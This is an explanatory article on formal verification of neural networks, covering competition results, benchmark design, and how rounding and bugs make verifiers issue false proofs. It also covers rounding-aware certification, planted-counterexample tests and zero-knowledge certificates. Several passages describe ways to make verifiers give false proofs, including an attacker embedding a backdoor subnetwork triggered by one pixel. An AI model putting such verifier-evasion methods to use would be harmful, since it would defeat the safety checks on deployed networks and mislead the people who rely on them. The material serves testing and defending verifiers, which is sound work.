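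The running example shows one way to do this. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (2, 0), the input z1 = x1 + x2 of the first neuron lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable. An extra layer can compute z1 as

2 + ReLU(z1 − 2) − ReLU(2 − z1)

and pass it to the original neuron. This expression equals z1 for every input, but both of its ReLUs are unstable in the ball. At z1 = 2 both are really zero, yet the triangle relaxation lets each be anything from 0 to 0.5. The neuron's output could then be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, when it is really 2.

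The 2026 benchmark had 120 questions, some original and some rewritten, and allowed three times as much time for the rewritten ones. Seven tools, including SuperSimple, found all 24 known violations, but their number of proofs ranged from nine for n2v, a new tool from Vanderbilt University, to 96 for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. This is consistent with how the rewriting works, because it preserves every counterexample but makes the relaxations looser.

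α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 120 questions, so even this benchmark no longer separates the leaders. The published totals also combine original and rewritten questions, so they do not show how much harder the rewriting made the proofs.

### Changes since earlier contests

The 2025 contest had 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 1566.9 out of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2 and PyRAT with 1228.4. α,β-CROWN scored about 98% of the maximum in both years, and PyRAT scored 76% to 77%. NeuralSAT fell from 89% to 72%, although both reports list the same version of its code, so the drop probably reflects differences in the questions, rules and competing tools.

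α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 questions in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but this is no measure of progress because the later contest had eight more benchmarks. The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks allow a comparison over a longer period, because the benchmark still uses the ten properties from the 2017 Reluplex study. Reluplex timed out on four networks for one of these properties. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 questions in the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

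### Who chooses the questions

Participants propose many of the benchmarks themselves. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular ones, alone or with others. About half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT came from these seven, but none of its lead over Vibecheck did, because Vibecheck scored slightly higher on them in total (646 to 644). α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the other 17.

How designers filter questions also affects the results. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust. This helps explain why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and its tuned version, proved nothing there. For Challenging Certified Training, designers chose questions based on α,β-CROWN's running times. For a power-grid benchmark, they adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted error so that a simple PGD attack would fail.

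Such filters make a benchmark more informative about hard cases, but the share of questions a tool answers is then a poor predictor of how it would do on randomly chosen images.

Teams see the benchmarks in advance, so they can also tune their tools to each one. König notes that an ordinary user is more likely to run a tool with its default settings. NeuralSAT's developers don't tune it this way, so its score may better indicate how it performs in ordinary use than the scores of tuned tools do.

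### Tools that complement each other

A ranking also hides whether two tools answer the same questions. König tested eight complete verifiers with default settings on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per question. These are the results for the three tools that use graphics processors, on 2,500 questions per dataset about ReLU networks at ε = 0.012:

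| Tool | MNIST: solved | MNIST: solved by no other | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: solved by no other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

In the table, "No other" refers to the other two tools. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST questions, but MN-BaB and BaDNB together solved all of those and some others. BaDNB came last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10.

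Some of this variety comes from software faults rather than the strengths of the verification methods. BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because of unsupported network structures or other technical problems, and α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB returned undefined errors on some CIFAR-10 networks. The versions König tested are also several years old.

Combining tools can help even without extra computing time. Among the tools that run on ordinary processors, Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 questions in an hour each and VeriNet solved 841. Together, running for half an hour each, they solved 963.

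König also reanalysed the 2022 contest and found much less variety among the tools that use graphics processors. α,β-CROWN almost completely dominated the other two. Marabou, which doesn't use a graphics processor, still solved 36 questions about convolutional networks that no other tool solved. König attributes the difference between the two analyses mainly to the greater number and range of networks in the larger study. The contestants had also tuned their tools to the questions, which could be another cause.

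In 2026, α,β-CROWN correctly answered all but 209 of the 3,373 regular questions, so running all the other tools as well could have raised the number of correct answers by at most about 7%. A second tool may help much more on an unfamiliar network with default settings.

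## How a verifier can be wrong

A verifier can report "proved" when a counterexample exists, even if its method is mathematically sound. The proof may apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds every result. The verifier may also make rounding errors, or its code may contain a bug.

### A sum that depends on the order

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. The order of a sum then matters:

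(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add hundreds of products, and different programs add them in different orders, which can change the rounded result. Rounding can also change the shape of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

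Rounding can invalidate a proof, as adding a layer to the running example shows. The layer adds 16,777,218 to both h1 and h2, and the score of class B then subtracts twice that number. In exact arithmetic the additions and subtraction cancel, so the classifier is still robust at radius 1. At the input (1, 0), both neurons equal 1 before the addition. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 2 apart, and the standard rounding rule turns 16,777,219 into 16,777,220. Each neuron then contributes 2 instead of 1, so class B scores 4 while class A still scores 2.5, and the classifier outputs B instead of A.

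Most leading verifiers do not account for this problem. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

### Counterexamples to proofs about trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such errors in MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, using ordinary trained networks. Their search has three steps.

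1. Darken a test image until its brightness is just at the limit of what MIPVerify can prove. It proves the image robust at one brightness, but not at another that differs by less than 10⁻⁷.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input with almost the lowest margin in the ball around the image it proved robust. This margin is very close to zero.
3. Change that input at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, staying inside the ball, and keep the changes that lower the margin. Stop when the network misclassifies the input.

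They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five common methods of computing a convolution. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced a counterexample to a proof, with at least eight for each method. Winograd convolution, the fastest method, has the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82.

This shows that someone who can choose the input can find false proofs from MIPVerify. The search deliberately chose images with almost no margin, so it doesn't measure how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images.

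Loose bounds give some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. But this protection disappears if the attacker also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one class always scores 10⁻⁷ and the other class's score comes from a ReLU neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off, but rounding errors could turn it on and change the answer. The attack worked with all five ways of computing a convolution.

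Jia and Rinard recommend bounds that include the rounding errors of both the verifier and the deployed network. They reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the rounding error has no fixed size and an attacker can enlarge it by scaling the scores. Another option is to restrict the network's values to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes any differences between programs.

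### A solver that loses a 1

Rounding error can also occur in the verifier alone. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network built around one neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a very large number. The deployed network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. But if a solver computes ω + 1 − ω in 64-bit arithmetic, it can get 0 once ω exceeds 2^53. The verifier then treats the neuron as off for every input and misses all the inputs that belong to the other class.

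MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 tested networks of this form, with each of three solvers. The neuron's value changes from 1 to 0, so these errors are not borderline cases like those of Jia and Rinard.

A weight this large would be easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over many layers, replacing a weight of 2^54 with a chain of 50 weights of about 2 each. At that size, between 92% and 99% of the disguised networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and with larger values of ω all of them did.

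An attacker could add the small network to an ordinary classifier as a backdoor that a chosen pattern activates. For MNIST, the pattern is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, since that pixel is black in every MNIST image. A tiny change to the weights defeats this attack, but its inventors expect that others are possible.

### False certificates from a formally verified program

Murray tested a certifier whose false certificates could come only from rounding in the deployed network. The certifier does the Lipschitz check in exact fractions, and its developers, Tobler and colleagues, proved the program correct. It was unclear whether any false certificates would occur, because a Lipschitz check usually overestimates how much the network's output can change, and that margin could absorb the rounding errors.

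The first search looked for any false certificate. It moved from a test image across the boundary between two classes, then repeatedly halved the interval to find two nearby points that the network classified differently in 32-bit arithmetic. It found 30 counterexamples for each of three networks, at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

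Radii below 10⁻⁵ have no practical importance, so Murray ran a second search on unmodified test images at the radii for which the networks were meant to be robust. For MNIST, one such radius was 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.011. PGD found no counterexample to any certificate on these naturally trained networks.

The result changed when an attacker could edit the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect from the scores, much like the extra layer in the running example. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. Adding constants does not change a Lipschitz constant, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but PGD found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing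 images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds because PGD can miss counterexamples.

### A separate bound on rounding error

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can make a score jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so no constant can describe the network as it actually runs. Murray keeps the constant L for the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. The new check is

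m̂(x) − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0

where m̂(x) is the margin the deployed network computes at x, E_x limits the rounding error in that margin, and E_ball limits the error at any input in the ball. The argument has three steps:

- The computed margin at another input x' in the ball is at least its exact margin minus E_ball.
- The exact margin at x' is at least the exact margin at x minus L·ε.
- The exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_x.

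The method computes the error limits layer by layer. If D is the limit after one layer, the limit after the next is

g·D + r

where g is slightly more than the largest factor by which that layer stretches any vector, and r is the new rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 784 products can cause an error of up to about 0.005% of the sum of their absolute values. The new error therefore grows with the size of the numbers, which is why the check refuses to certify anything on the networks with huge added constants. It also rejected every false certificate from the first search.

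Before deployment, a tester can tighten the rounding limits by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table gives certified accuracy with and without the rounding limits. HIGGS is a set of particle physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | With rounding limits | With limits and measurements |
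|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

The effect is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 200 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and about 35 times on EMNIST. The network's size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

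Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. GPUPoly, an older bound-propagation tool, also allows for rounding, but it adds an allowance for every product in its calculation. In its 32-bit mode, it certified 90.46% of images on the MNIST network and 0.02% on the CIFAR-10 network, even though it only had to cover a smaller ℓ∞ ball inside each ℓ2 ball. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither could certify anything.

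Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. But the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has not been proved correct, so it could still contain a bug.

### Tests with planted counterexamples

Bugs in verifiers are hard to find by comparing tools, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers, and no tool found a violation. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound.

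For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to have known counterexamples. They chose a random input near the edge of each norm ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the ball correctly. They then discarded every planted counterexample in a ball where AutoAttack or PGD with 1,000 restarts found a violation, which left 206. In the two networks they examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

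Any proof in one of these balls is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned false proofs for all ten affected questions about two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its average. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which was written as if neighbouring patches never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

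The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three other networks. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs.

Two verifiers that use the same library to compute bounds can make the same mistake, so their agreement can be weak evidence that a result is correct.

The original test also includes ordinary questions, so that developers cannot assume every ball contains a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that every question in the 2025 competition version had a counterexample. Such a test still catches accidental bugs, but a developer could pass it with a verifier that never answers "proved".

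SAT ReLU networks also provide known answers. They encode logical formulas, much like the network in the proof that verification is NP-complete, so a designer who knows whether a formula has a solution also knows the correct verdict. Manino and colleagues include 48 safe and 48 unsafe such networks in a collection of 912 test programs written in C.

They used the collection to test eight general software verifiers, which analyse the program that actually runs, including its rounding, and so should avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%, so about one in five definite verdicts was wrong.

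A verifier can also test itself while it runs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it has computed. In the running example at radius 1, the first neuron's output should lie between 0 and 2, so a measured value of 2.1 would reveal an error. Passing this test does not prove that the bounds are correct, because values may fall outside them at inputs that ACT did not sample.

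### Checking a counterexample

A claimed counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because checking it takes only one run of the network. But rounding can make the result ambiguous when the margin is close to zero.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the exact conditions for a violation by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found an input that violated only the relaxed version.

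The 2026 competition runs each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and ignores any outputs the verifier supplied. The verdict depends on how well the input and the computed scores match the specification.

| Input | Computed scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted region | Satisfy the conditions exactly | Accepted, and refutes any tool that answered "proved" |
| Inside the permitted region | Miss by at most 0.0001 | No penalty, but cannot refute another tool's proof |
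| Outside the permitted region | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

Suppose the running example asks about a radius of 1.24996, just below the critical ε of 1.25. The property holds, because the smallest margin in the ball is 0.00008. The input (1.25, 0) has a margin of zero, but it lies outside the ball. A tool that submits (1.24996, 0) as a counterexample receives no penalty, because the scores miss the condition by less than 0.0001. A tool that proves the property also keeps its points.

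The rule makes verdicts reproducible, but a different program or processor could still give a different result when the margin is almost zero. An accepted counterexample shows only that a proof is false for the network as ONNX Runtime computes it, not whether the cause was a bug or rounding. The penalties through which NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks in 2026 are therefore evidence of wrong verdicts, but not of their cause.

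### Certificates for proofs

To accept a "proved" verdict, a user must either trust the verifier or be able to check its reasoning. A proof certificate records that reasoning so that a much smaller program can check it.

In the running example at radius 1, the certificate could list the three final cases from branch and bound, with a bound on the margin for each. If both neurons are on, the margin is 2.5 − 2·x1. The certificate would list a multiplier of 2 for the condition x1 ≤ 1, which shows that the margin is at least 0.5. A checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right. It must also confirm the limits behind any relaxation, such as the upper line for h2 when h1 is off. It can do all this in exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier chose the splits or the multipliers.

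The size of such a certificate depends on the number of cases. For the CIFAR-10 problems on which β-CROWN needed more than 200,000 subproblems on average, a certificate might contain around 100,000 final cases, each with its own multipliers. Cutting planes reduce the number of cases, but the certificate would also have to include a justification for every cut.

In 2022, Isac and colleagues described a verifier that produces checkable proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot test most other tools. A planted counterexample can test any tool that accepts the network, but it can reveal an error only on the verification problem that contains it.

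Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct once, as Tobler and colleagues did. This requires an exact definition of the files the program reads. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the first version of VNN-LIB had no such definition, so no one could prove that a tool reading it was sound.

Neither approach accounts for the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic unless the proof includes rounding. If the layer with 16,777,218 were added to the running example, the network would still have a valid certificate in exact fractions, even though the 32-bit version classifies (1, 0) as B.

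### Proofs about secret networks

A company may want to show that its network is robust without publishing the weights, which an ordinary checker would need. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers in it. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) apply such proofs to interval bounds and present their system as the first zero-knowledge method for certifying robustness.

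Rounding is a greater problem for a verifier that uses zero-knowledge proofs than for an ordinary one. These proofs work with whole numbers in a finite range, so the system must represent fractions with a fixed number of digits, which loses more precision than floating-point arithmetic. Earlier systems for certifying other properties of secret networks did not fully account for this loss and could issue false certificates. Azkaban uses versions of addition, multiplication and division that keep the bounds sound despite rounding. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks, and it certifies individual fairness up to 100 times as fast as the best earlier system.

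A verifier that relies on interval bounds is limited in what it can certify, because these bounds are usually loose unless training has made them tight. A company would probably need to train its network this way before the verifier could certify many inputs.
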